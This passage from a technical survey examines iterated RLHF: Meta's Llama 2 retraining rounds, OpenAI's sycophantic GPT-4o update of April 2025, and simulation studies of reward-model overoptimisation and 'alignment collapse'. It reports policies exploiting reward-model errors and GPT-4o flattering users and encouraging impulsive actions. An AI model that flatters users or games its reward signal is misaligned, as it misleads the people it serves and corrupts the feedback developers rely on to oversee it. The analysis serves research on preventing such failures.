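They say they collected comparisons in weekly batches because each improvement to the policy changes the distribution of its answers, and a reward model that hasn't seen the new answers can quickly become less accurate. Before each new round of policy training, they collected comparisons on answers from the latest versions. They cite earlier research for the claim about accuracy, not an experiment of their own.

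The rounds produced five policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to the fourth version, Touvron and colleagues used only rejection sampling. The current policy generated several answers to each prompt, the best available reward model selected one, and the policy was trained to imitate the selected answers. This method is best-of-n followed by supervised fine-tuning. After the fourth version, they ran PPO on the policy that rejection sampling had produced.

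The two methods expose the reward model to different amounts of drift. In rejection sampling, a fixed policy writes all the answers in a round. In PPO, the policy changes after each batch, so later answers can move further from those in the latest comparisons. Meta's PPO runs lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers in total. Meta used rejection sampling only with the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller models learned from that model's answers, which were off-policy for them.

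Updating the policy in rounds also caused forgetting. At first, each version trained only on answers sampled from the version before it. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines of poetry, though it had improved overall. Touvron and colleagues then added the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data. They report that this solved the problem, but they give no figures. A reward model with up-to-date labels can't prevent this kind of forgetting if the training prompts and answers no longer involve the skill.

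#### How Meta looked for drift

The Llama 2 team first compared candidate policies using scores from its latest reward models. It also scored them with a more general reward model, trained on a variety of public preference datasets, to check whether the main reward models were diverging from human preferences. The team saw no such divergence and suggested that repeated updates might be why.

The check resembles Anthropic's test with two reward models but uses more varied data for the second one. It still isn't fully independent, because Meta's main reward models had also trained on public preference data. The suggested explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a comparable run with a fixed reward model. That comparison is easier to make in controlled simulations of repeated RLHF.

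Meta's own reward models gave the final version a larger lead over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still preferred it more than 60% of the time. In a separate test with about 4,000 prompts, human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter model in 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% a tie and preferred ChatGPT in 32.5%. The tests used different prompts, but the figures suggest that automated judges can exaggerate a policy's lead even when its reward models were trained on recent labels.

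In each new round of labelling, Meta also had annotators compare answers from the new policy with answers from the previous one. Meta could then use the same labels to train the next reward model and to check whether the new policy had become worse.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

Fresh feedback can also make a policy worse if people reward the wrong behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was much more sycophantic than the old one. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company changed and why its tests didn't stop the release.

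OpenAI trains its chat models with several weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data.

#### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI reports the new reward signal, the more sycophantic behaviour and the test results before release as facts, but it is more tentative about the cause. Its early assessment is that several changes looked beneficial individually but may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably added to the problem. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence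 that it did so generally.

Changes can look harmless when tested one at a time but have a large effect together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reference policy gives a candid answer and a flattering one equally often, β is 0.2, and the combined reward scores the candid answer 1 point higher. Three changes each reduce that lead by 0.4. The ideal policy gives the candid answer 99% of the time with no changes, 95% with one, 73% with two and 27% with all three.

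OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removes the changes one by one, so it can't establish how much the user ratings contributed. The company's first statement emphasized them more. In that statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

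If the suspected cause is right, this failure differs from the one in Pong, where the labels were correct but came from the wrong stage of training. ChatGPT's users were rating a deployed model's answers, so their feedback was recent and relevant, but a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment. More such ratings would have made predictions of users' immediate approval more accurate and could have strengthened the bias.

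Anthropic's comparisons had a similar weakness, because its crowdworkers often preferred answers that contained web links, even when the links didn't work. Retraining a reward model weekly would teach it this preference more reliably, because the preference is a real pattern in the labels.

#### Tests that missed the problem

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour. The small share of users who were given the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

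The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward signal because they also partly measured users' immediate approval. OpenAI uses them to look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If flattery earns a thumbs-up in training, it will probably earn one in the test too. Anthropic's second reward model, by contrast, at least learned from different comparisons. OpenAI says the A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal the problem in enough detail.

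OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation) to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

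OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before general release. These measures make it easier to catch a bad policy before or soon after release, but they don't by themselves change the reward that produced it. OpenAI didn't say in its account whether later updates kept the thumbs-up signal.

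### What recent reports disclose

Sampling new answers from the policy, as Mistral AI and the Apertus team do in online DPO, doesn't update the judge that scores them. Recent technical reports often describe the sampling in detail but say less about updating the judge.

*Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open post-training recipe, uses on-policy reinforcement learning instead of DPO so that the reward applies to the policy's own answers. The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing open reward model, and the developers collected no new human labels for it. They took the prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset, but didn't use its old answers or preference labels in this training. They also subtracted a length penalty from the reward, because earlier training stages had made the answers longer without making them correspondingly more useful.

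With a ready-made reward model, the developers could adapt the prompts to what it could judge. They considered HelpSteer3, a preference dataset on which the reward model separated the stored preferred and rejected answers more widely than on any other they examined. But during on-policy training, the reward model had difficulty consistently scoring the policy's own answers to the dataset's broad, complex instructions.

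The *Rufus-Air* team also recorded reward-model scores every five training steps on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a separate benchmark. These scores can show whether improvements carry over to other prompts, but they can't replace human ratings, because the policy may raise them by exploiting the same reward-model errors on the new prompts.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes two sources of reward. Rules check the results of tasks with verifiable solutions, while generative reward models assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance, level of detail and visual appeal in chat, coding, search and other tasks. To reduce reward hacking, Moonshot AI gives the generative reward models several alternative sets of criteria suited to different contexts, so that the policy can't optimise for a single set.

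Varying the criteria doesn't retrain the judge on the policy's latest answers, and if the same language model applies all the criteria, it may make the same mistake under each. The report's reinforcement learning section doesn't say whether the generative reward models changed during training. For the earlier Kimi K2, Moonshot AI kept updating the judge as the policy trained, using the policy's answers to problems with checkable solutions.

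OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists the kinds of reward the company uses, but not their weights or how often it retrains the reward models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the main reward signal was still accurate on the policy's answers before the April update, or whether an outdated reward model had already made it easier for user ratings to outweigh that signal.

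## Four rounds of iterated RLHF in simulation

Company reports leave open whether retraining the reward model fixes overoptimisation or only delays it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies this question in simulation, using a gold reward model.

### The loop and its three choices

The policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on instructions from AlpacaFarm. Each round had five steps:

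1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. In the first round, this is the fine-tuned starting model.
2. The gold model, which has 7 billion parameters, labels the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in most runs, trains on the comparisons.
4. PPO trains the policy against the reward model for 6,000 steps.
5. The trained policy writes the answers for the next round.

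Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 held-out instructions with both the reward model and the gold model. They varied three decisions a developer has to make between rounds.

| Decision | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The newest round's, an equally large sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled |
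| Which reward to optimise | The newest reward model's score, the average or the lowest of all rounds' scores, or the score of one model with averaged weights |
| Where the policy starts | The original fine-tuned model, last round's policy, or weights part-way between the two |

The newest comparisons cover the policy's most recent answers. A policy that restarts from the original model also produces the kinds of answer it gave in earlier rounds as it trains, and a reward model trained only on late answers may misjudge those. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds covers both, but the dataset grows to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round.

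Combining reward models can keep the information from earlier rounds without retraining on all of it. If one of four models overrates an answer by 4 points and the other three are right, the average overrates it by 1 point and the lowest score doesn't overrate it. Continuing to train the policy from the previous round preserves whatever it has learned, including how to exploit the previous reward model.

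### What retraining changed

In the first round, the gold score collapsed when the policy moved too far and fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. With all the data pooled and the policy restarted each time, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round, and the policy earned more gold reward at a given KL. The improvements shrank as the gap closed and levelled off after about three rounds.

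Pooling gave the highest gold scores of the three data strategies, with the clearest lead at a KL between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling from all rounds scored slightly higher than using only the newest data. Since those two strategies use the same number of comparisons, mixing old and new answers seems to matter less than having more comparisons. In the fourth round, all three strategies kept the gold score positive even at high KL.

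The newest-data runs are the clearest evidence that the source of the answers matters. Their fourth reward model was trained on the same number of comparisons as the first, but the policy trained on it did much better and didn't collapse. The advantage of pooling is harder to interpret because the experiments don't include a first-round reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, which would show how much of the advantage comes from the extra labels alone.

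Combining the reward models helped little. Up to a KL of about 50 nats, all the methods reached similar gold scores, and averaging the four models' scores was not significantly better than using the newest model, although it takes more memory and time. Averaging their weights made a difference only at intermediate KL. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, conservative ensembles with a small KL penalty had prevented overoptimisation in a single round. But each of Wolf's reward models was trained on answers from a different round, so each was probably unreliable on answers from the other rounds.

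When the reward model had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the methods that used the average or the lowest score improved the most, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling's results.

### Why an overoptimised policy may not recover

Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most robust choice. A policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted but used the same data strategy improved in every round.

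Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of entropy, meaning that long optimisation had made the policy's answers less varied. Suppose a policy exploits a flaw so consistently that it writes a good answer only once in 1,000 attempts. About two of the next 1,000 comparison pairs will contain a good answer, so the new reward model learns little except which bad answers are least bad. Even a perfect reward model would improve the policy slowly, because PPO collected 256 answers at a time in these experiments, and 77% of those batches would contain no good answer to reinforce.

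Starting from weights part-way between the original model and the last policy worked better. On average the gold score rose steadily over the rounds, and more so with the larger reward model, but it stayed below the score from restarting. Seeds that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover. Wolf and colleagues suspect that this method could match restarting after more rounds, but they didn't test it.

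The drawback of restarting is that each policy has to relearn everything within its 6,000 steps. Improvement passes to the next round only through the reward model and its data. A restart would discard much more training for a developer whose policy has already been through weeks of reinforcement learning than it did here, where four full rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU.

### Cured or postponed

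The few highest-scoring answers influence the policy most, but errors on them may not show up in average scores. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of reward model and gold model scores, after rescaling each to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They measured the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

With pooled data, the discrepancy fell at first in every round, as the policy's answers came to resemble those in the latest comparisons. It then rose again at high KL, fastest in the first round. This looks like postponement. Fresh comparisons extend the region where the reward model is reliable, and a policy that trains for long enough can leave that region too. (The measure has a blind spot, since it ignores which answer got which score. If the gold model gives three answers −1, 0 and 1 and the reward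 model gives them 1, 0 and −1, the discrepancy is zero and the ranking is backwards.)

Gao and colleagues had predicted that iterated RLHF would reduce the errors caused by unfamiliar answers but not the loss caused by random noise. Their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), shows why. Suppose k rounds each move the policy by d/k, and each new reward model is as reliable around the current policy as the first one was around the original. The total gold reward is then

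k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

Retraining adds the last term of the formula but does not change α, which noise lowers. With the earlier invented values (α = 0.4, β = 0.15, d = 5.3), the gold reward is 0.79 after one round, 1.35 after two, 1.67 after three and 1.90 after four, so each further round adds less. These shrinking gains roughly match Wolf's results. However, the formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped in the previous round, and that option failed.

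The loop is also not guaranteed to converge. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues relate it to performative prediction, the theory of models whose use changes the data they have to predict. A reward model is "performatively stable" if training a policy on it, and then retraining it on that policy's answers, gives the same reward model. Repeated retraining is known to converge to such a model if the loss meets certain conditions and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the answers. Policy training generally breaks that last condition. In the example with four answers, lowering D's score from 5 to 4 at β = 0.5 cuts its share of the ideal policy's answers from 51% to 12%.

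### How far the simulation carries over

The models were tiny by current standards, and at least one finding already changed between 70 and 160 million parameters. Pooling's advantage over combined reward models could therefore disappear at larger sizes.

The amount of data is a less obvious problem. Wolf's first reward model had only 1,000 comparisons, while reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues needed 2,000 to do better than guessing. Pooling brought Wolf's total to 2,000 in the second round. The two set-ups differ, so the threshold may too, but extra comparisons probably help more here than they would at a company that starts with tens of thousands.

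The simulated labeller also applies the same standard in every round, unlike human raters. The results are best read as showing how well retraining can address distribution shift when nothing is wrong with the feedback.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Each round of the loop needs new labels, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. Ackermann and colleagues avoid this by making the old comparisons count in proportion to how likely the current policy would be to produce them. For a stored pair of answers a and b, the weight is

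w = π(a)/π₁(a) × π(b)/π₁(b),

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the starting policy that wrote the pair. Training then minimises the average of w times the usual loss. The labels need no correction, because people's choice between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. With unlimited data, this gives the same reward model as new comparisons of the current policy's answers would.

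The example with four answers shows both the benefit and the difficulty. These are the weights for the ideal policies at the two values of β:

| Pair | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.36 | 0.22 |
| B and C | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| A and D | 74 | 650 |

With reweighting, a pair with A and D counts as much as 74 average pairs, or 650 after more optimisation, so it now strongly affects the reward model's training. But 1,000 random pairs include only about two with D. The new score for D, the policy's most common answer, would depend on those two labels, and one careless label could train the reward model to score D highly. If no stored pair contains D, reweighting can't help.

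The weights are more extreme for text because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy makes every token 10% more probable, a pair of 50-token summaries gets a weight of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues proved a bound on the reweighted model's excess loss that is proportional to the largest weight. The bound is also roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight is 10 times as big, the same guarantee requires about 100 times as much data.

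To fix this, they flatten the weights by raising them to a small power, 0.001 in the main language experiments. That turns 14,000 into 1.01 and e^100 into 1.1. They describe this as roughly the geometric mean of the token-level ratios for answers of 106 tokens. But for a pair of such answers, the exponent of a true geometric mean would be 1/212, almost five times as large.

#### The results and what produced them

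The gains extended beyond the 1-billion-parameter summariser to other models and tasks. The table gives win rates from single runs of these, with the gold model judging outputs against the datasets' reference answers. The first round uses the ordinary reward model, and each later round begins with a reweighted model.

| Policy and task | Standard training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
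| Qwen2.5-1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia-1B, short chat answers | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, short chat answers | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The 28-point gain for Pythia-2.8B partly reflects a weak baseline, since DPO reached 64.8% with the same model. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge, three rounds raised Pythia-1B's win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Computing time was modestly higher, at 653 minutes against 549 for standard PPO. Later rounds added less here too, as the win rate in a longer run was 71.7% after three rounds, 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five.

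In the earlier ablation, most of the gain came from the moving KL reference point, not from reweighting. Varying the flattening exponent from 0.001 to 0.03 changes the weights enormously, but the win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% showed no trend, against 64.4% for PPO. Retraining may help simply because a second reward model, even one trained on the same pairs with equal weights, will make somewhat different random errors, so the policy can no longer exploit some of the flaws it had learned to exploit. The ablations don't include a run with a reward model retrained on equal weights, which would be easy to add.

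Switching to a retrained reward model every 10,000 training samples gave lower final scores than switching every 100,000, probably because each switch also resets the network that estimates PPO's baseline, which then needs time to become accurate again. The method also requires the probabilities that the original policy gave to the stored answers, which rules out many public datasets with answers from a mixture of models.

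### Learning from unlabelled answers

A reward model can also train on the policy's new answers without anyone labelling them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, Lang, Huang and Li (2024) first ran ordinary RLHF. They then sampled 10 answers to each prompt from the trained policy, refined the reward model on those answers, and trained a new policy starting from the original model. They tested two ways of using the samples.

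One version generates synthetic preferences by majority. A separate language model groups the 10 answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If the largest group holds at least half the answers, its highest-scoring member becomes the preferred answer, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, this version skips the prompt. The other version adds no preferences. It treats two answers to the same prompt as two views of the same content, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep only what they share.

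Human raters preferred the LLaMA-7B policies' answers over an older OpenAI model's 55.1% of the time after PPO, 56.5% with the shared-content version and 57.4% with synthetic preferences. The test had 805 prompts, so chance could explain differences of this size. Simulated raters ranked the three methods in the same order, at 46.8%, 49.1% and 50.2%.

The synthetic labels agreed with AlpacaFarm's simulated annotator only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Labels from the old reward model on random pairs agreed 56% of the time, and labels from the policy itself 52%. Agreement among samples suggests an answer is correct when a question has one right answer. The filter tended to accept prompts such as finding synonyms for "tenacious" and reject open-ended ones such as describing one's day in five words. The method therefore adds least on creative and subjective prompts, where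 human preference matters most.

Majority voting can also reinforce the error that retraining is meant to remove. In the example with four answers, D makes up 51% of the policy's answers at β = 0.5. In more than half of samples of 10, D would be the largest group and pass the threshold, so the method would label D, the worst answer, as preferred. Reweighting at least relies on human labels. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) updates the stored labels with the reward model's own predictions during training, so, like majority voting, it adds no outside evidence about the new answers.

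Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented the synthetic-preference version and compared it with standard PPO. It did better than PPO in one of four cases, Pythia-1B on chat answers (23.6% against 21.3%), and worse in the other three. On summaries with Pythia-1B, it averaged 57.1% over three seeds, against 62.9% for PPO, and its results varied more between seeds (a standard deviation of 9.7 points against 2.7).

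## Alignment collapse: when the policy shapes the data that retrain its reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy's answers become training data for the next reward model. An update to the policy therefore changes both the scores it gets from the current reward model and what the next reward model learns. PPO and similar algorithms account only for the change in scores. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, derive the effect on the next reward model and argue that ignoring it can make repeated retraining fail.

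### A leader and a follower

Their analysis treats the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes its best response. A leader who can predict that response may do better with a move that looks worse at first.

In this game, the policy is the leader and the reward model is the follower. Developers fix the policy, people label the answers it generates, and training fits the reward model to those labels. Neither model has to plan, because the game only describes what each training procedure optimises. The description fits best when developers train the reward model almost to convergence between policy updates.

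### Two parts of the gradient

A reward model with one trainable parameter, w, is enough to show the effect. Suppose it scores an answer as w × x, where x measures how detailed the answer is. The policy writes a padded answer (x = 2, true quality 0.8) with probability p and a concise one (x = 1, true quality 1) otherwise. The reward model learns from true quality by least squares instead of from preference pairs, as in the simplified setting that Gauthier and colleagues analyse first. The example leaves out the KL penalty.

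At p = 0.5, the best fit is w = 0.52, so the concise answer scores 0.52 and the padded one 1.04. The policy's average score is J = w × (1 + p). If w*(p) is the best fit for a given policy, the score after retraining is F(p) = J(p, w*(p)), and the chain rule gives

dF/dp = ∂J/∂p + (∂J/∂w) × (dw*/dp).

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. It equals 0.52, so ordinary training makes padded answers more common. Gauthier and colleagues call the second term the parameter-steering term. Raising w by 1 would raise the policy's average score by 1.5, but w*(p) falls at a rate of 0.384 as padded answers become more common, because the data then contain more answers that the reward model overrates. The second term is therefore 1.5 × (−0.384) = −0.576. The two terms sum to −0.056, which favours concise answers.

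Influence functions divide the second term among individual answers. An influence function, a tool from robust statistics, measures how much a fitted parameter would change if one example received slightly more weight in the data. In this case,

influence = −(score − true quality) × x / (average of x²).

The numerator gives the direction in which training on the answer pushes w, and the denominator measures how strongly the rest of the data constrain w. Multiplying the influence by 1.5 gives the answer's effect on the policy's average score through retraining. Adding this effect to the answer's current score gives its effective reward.

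| Answer | True quality | Score | Influence on w | Steering term | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 | 0.52 | +0.192 | +0.288 | 0.808 |
| Padded | 0.8 | 1.04 | −0.192 | −0.288 | 0.752 |

The padded answer loses reward because it is overrated, and the concise one gains because it is underrated. In a real network, w is a long list of parameters, and dividing by the average of x² becomes multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the reward model's loss.

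#### Higher scores after retraining can still be wrong

Following the full gradient raises the policy's score after retraining, but that score can still differ from true quality. Gauthier and colleagues' description of such a policy as naturally self-correcting is therefore too general.

Suppose the policy could also write a cryptic answer with x = −1 and a true quality of −1. The reward model scores it at −0.52, which is 0.48 too high. To lower that score, training has to raise w, which also raises the scores of the other two answers. The steering term therefore gives this bad answer a bonus of 0.288.

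The problem would disappear in the special case where the reward model is fitted by unregularised least squares and can also learn a constant to add to every score. Its average score would then equal the average true quality of the policy's answers, so maximising one would maximise the other. This doesn't carry over to preference pairs, because Bradley–Terry training leaves the constant undetermined.

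An appendix to the paper describes sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overestimates. This is hard to reconcile with the claim of self-correction. The experiments don't test this explanation, and OpenAI suspected that a new mix of reward signals caused the sycophancy in its GPT-4o update.

### How retraining can leave an error in place

Gauthier and colleagues use the term "alignment collapse" for a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining the reward model on the resulting answers fails to correct those errors. The policy ends up producing poor answers that the reward model scores highly.

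In the one-parameter example, ordinary training continues until the policy writes only padded answers. Retraining the reward model on those answers gives w = 0.4, so the padded answer now scores 0.8, which matches its true quality. The concise answer scores only 0.4, although its true quality is 1, but the policy no longer writes it. A developer who tested the reward model on the policy's latest answers would therefore find no error, even though average true quality has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8.

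More labels wouldn't fix this, because the reward model is too simple. It would rank the concise answer first only if w were negative, which would make both scores negative too. No mixture of these two answers produces a fit with negative w.

Collapse doesn't require retraining to reinforce the errors being exploited, although the paper's summary describes it that way. Here retraining lowers the padded answer's score from 1.04 to 0.8, and the policy still doesn't recover. The appendix informally describes another route, in which the reward model corrects an overestimate only after the policy has moved on to answers that the reward model hasn't learned to score.

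The full gradient doesn't guarantee a recovery either. Once padded answers make up more than about 61% of the policy's output, it also pushes the policy towards padding. It does so even though, after retraining, a policy that wrote only concise answers would score 1 and one that wrote only padded answers would score 0.8. A correction based on this gradient therefore has to begin before the policy passes that threshold.

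Gauthier and colleagues proved a similar result for a linear reward model with many parameters. An answer is a list of numbers, and the reward model scores it by a weighted sum. With a penalty on the answer's squared length, the policy's best answer points in the same direction as the weights. Training on that answer can change only the weights' length, so if their direction is wrong at the start, it stays wrong. The proof assumes that the policy gives one exact best answer per round. A language model that samples varied answers would give the reward model more to learn from.

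### Foresighted policy optimisation

Their proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the missing term to the policy's reward, multiplied by a coefficient γ. It has three forms.

| Form | Correction added to an answer's score | Needs true quality or preferences for that answer | Needs the inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Average reward gradient · influence of the answer | Yes | Yes |
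| Relaxed | −(score − true quality) × squared length of the score's gradient | Yes | No |
| Lookahead | Score now − score before the last reward-model update | No | No |

The exact form is impractical for large networks because it requires the inverse Hessian. The relaxed form treats the Hessian as the identity matrix, replaces the average reward gradient with the gradient for the answer itself, and uses the reward model's current parameters instead of its best response. The result matches TracIn, an existing method for tracing how a training example affects a prediction.

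The second substitution changes the incentive because the squared length of a gradient can't be negative, so the relaxed form always penalises overrated answers. This makes it safer than the exact form in this respect, since the cryptic answer that gained a bonus under the exact form would now lose reward.

The relaxed form also feeds true quality directly into the policy's reward. If γ times the squared gradient length is 0.5, the corrected score is halfway between the reward model's score and true quality. If it is 1, the corrected score equals true quality. This makes good results for the relaxed form hard to interpret, because true quality isn't available in ordinary training when the policy generates answers.

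The lookahead form avoids this by estimating the error from changes in the reward model's own scores. One training step on an overrated answer lowers its score roughly in proportion to the error and the squared length of the gradient. So if an answer's score drops from 3.0 to 2.6 after an update, the lookahead form treats the answer as overrated and subtracts an amount proportional to 0.4. The derivation assumes the update trained on that same answer. In practice, the policy's candidates are new, so their scores change because of training on other answers.

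With preference pairs, the reward model's overconfidence replaces the error. If the reward model gives an answer an 80% chance of beating a reference answer and the labeller gives it 60%, the overconfidence is 0.2. The relaxed form requires asking the labeller for the 60% figure, while the lookahead form estimates the overconfidence from how the answer's lead over the reference changed in the last update.

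### Simulations with a known optimum

In the main simulation, an answer is a point in ten dimensions. True quality is highest at a target point, where it is 10, and falls to 8.2 at a distance of 1 and 1.7 at a distance of 3. The reward model is a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 training steps, and the reward model then trains on the latest 50 samples, five of them new. The reward model learns from exact quality values, so noisy feedback can't explain a failure.

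With standard training, the policy first moved towards the target and then drifted away, but with the relaxed correction it converged to the target. The results held across five random seeds.

The tests of standard training alone are more informative about the cause. Enlarging both of the reward model's hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Increasing the store of recent samples from 1 to 500 didn't consistently prevent it, but keeping every sample from the run let the policy approach the optimum even with the small network. The reward model's size therefore can't be the only cause, and the benefit of keeping old samples suggests that forgetting was also responsible.

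A second simulation used a linear reward model and 50 dimensions, only three of which affected true quality. Standard training drifted into the irrelevant dimensions, while the relaxed correction kept the policy close to the target. But with the published settings, γ times the squared gradient length is 1.2 at the target, so the policy's reward there is 1.2 times true quality minus 0.2 times the reward model's score, before the penalty on the answer's length. It isn't surprising that a policy with this reward finds the best answer, so the result is weak evidence for foresight in particular.

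### The test with Llama-3.2-1B

The language-model experiment started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ran for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight candidate answers of up to 32 tokens to one UltraFeedback prompt. Standard training selected the answer with the highest reward-model score, while the two FPO versions added their correction before selecting. The policy then trained to imitate the selected answer, and the reward model trained on a comparison between that answer and a reference answer. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote the reference answers and supplied the preferences.

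In a blind comparison, Qwen3.5-9B judged the final policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

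The relaxed form's lead is far too large to be due to chance in the judging. The lookahead form's lead is much less certain. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test, or 0.057 in a two-sided one, and neither figure accounts for differences between training runs, because each method was trained only once. All three policies scored about 49% on the MMLU benchmark, so general knowledge didn't suffer.

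The relaxed form uses the labeller's scores for all eight candidates before selecting one, while standard training gets a label only for the answer it has already selected. The relaxed form's advantage may therefore come mostly from this extra information rather than from foresight. The experiment has no control that simply mixes the labeller's score with the reward model's score, which would separate the effect of the extra information from that of the steering term.

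The labeller's score for an answer is the average log-probability it gives to the answer's tokens, apart from a constant and some clipping. It therefore gives higher scores to answers that the original Llama model would have been likely to write, and the policy started from that same model. Selecting partly by this score could work much like a KL penalty and keep the policy near its starting point. The evaluation doesn't include the starting policy, so the relaxed form may have won mainly because it changed the policy less. The evaluation also compares only final policies, so it doesn't show whether standard training made the policy worse over time, as collapse would require.

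Some of the gain in truthfulness may come from declining to answer. In the published examples, the relaxed policy declined to answer what percentage of the brain people use, while the standard policy wrongly answered 2%. But the relaxed policy also declined to answer which vaccines permanently modify DNA, which the standard policy correctly answered with "none".

The lookahead form deserves more attention because it needs no labels for rejected candidates. Its estimate had the same sign as the labeller-based overconfidence for 92.7% of candidates. But selection also depends on the size of the overconfidence. If the reward model overrates all eight answers to a prompt, the sign alone doesn't identify the one it overrates least. The correction changed the selected answer in 224 of the 500 iterations.

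#### How well the theory fits the experiments

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Gauthier and colleagues checked 81 points during the ten-dimensional simulation, and the loss wasn't strongly convex at any of them. The correction still pointed in nearly the same direction with and without the inverse Hessian (the average cosine similarity was 0.956, where 1 means the same direction). This supports the first of the three substitutions in a small network but doesn't test the other two.

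The language-model test trained only the reward model's final scoring layer. That brings the loss closer to the convex case, since fitting a single layer to fixed features is a form of logistic regression. It also limits what retraining can correct, because the reward model can't learn new features that distinguish good answers from overrated ones. Developers who retrain the whole network may see less collapse, but the theory would apply less well to their reward models.

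The timing also differs from the theory. Each model received 125 updates, one every four iterations, so the reward model never trained to convergence between policy updates. The experiment took about ten hours on a laptop, and Gauthier and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Who leads in earlier formulations

Researchers had described RLHF as a game of this kind before, but they disagreed about which model leads. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had treated the order as a design choice in a related problem, where an agent learns a model of its environment. In that framework, either the policy or the environment model can lead, provided that the leader learns slowly and the follower quickly.

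| Method | Leader | Follower | What the method solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| STA-RLHF | Policy | Reward model | The nested problem, by gradient updates |
| PARL | Reward model | Policy | The leader's full gradient, including how the best policy changes with the reward |
| *SAIL* | Reward model | Policy | A single problem, after DPO's formula removes the inner one |
| FPO | Policy | Reward model | Ordinary policy training with an approximate steering term |

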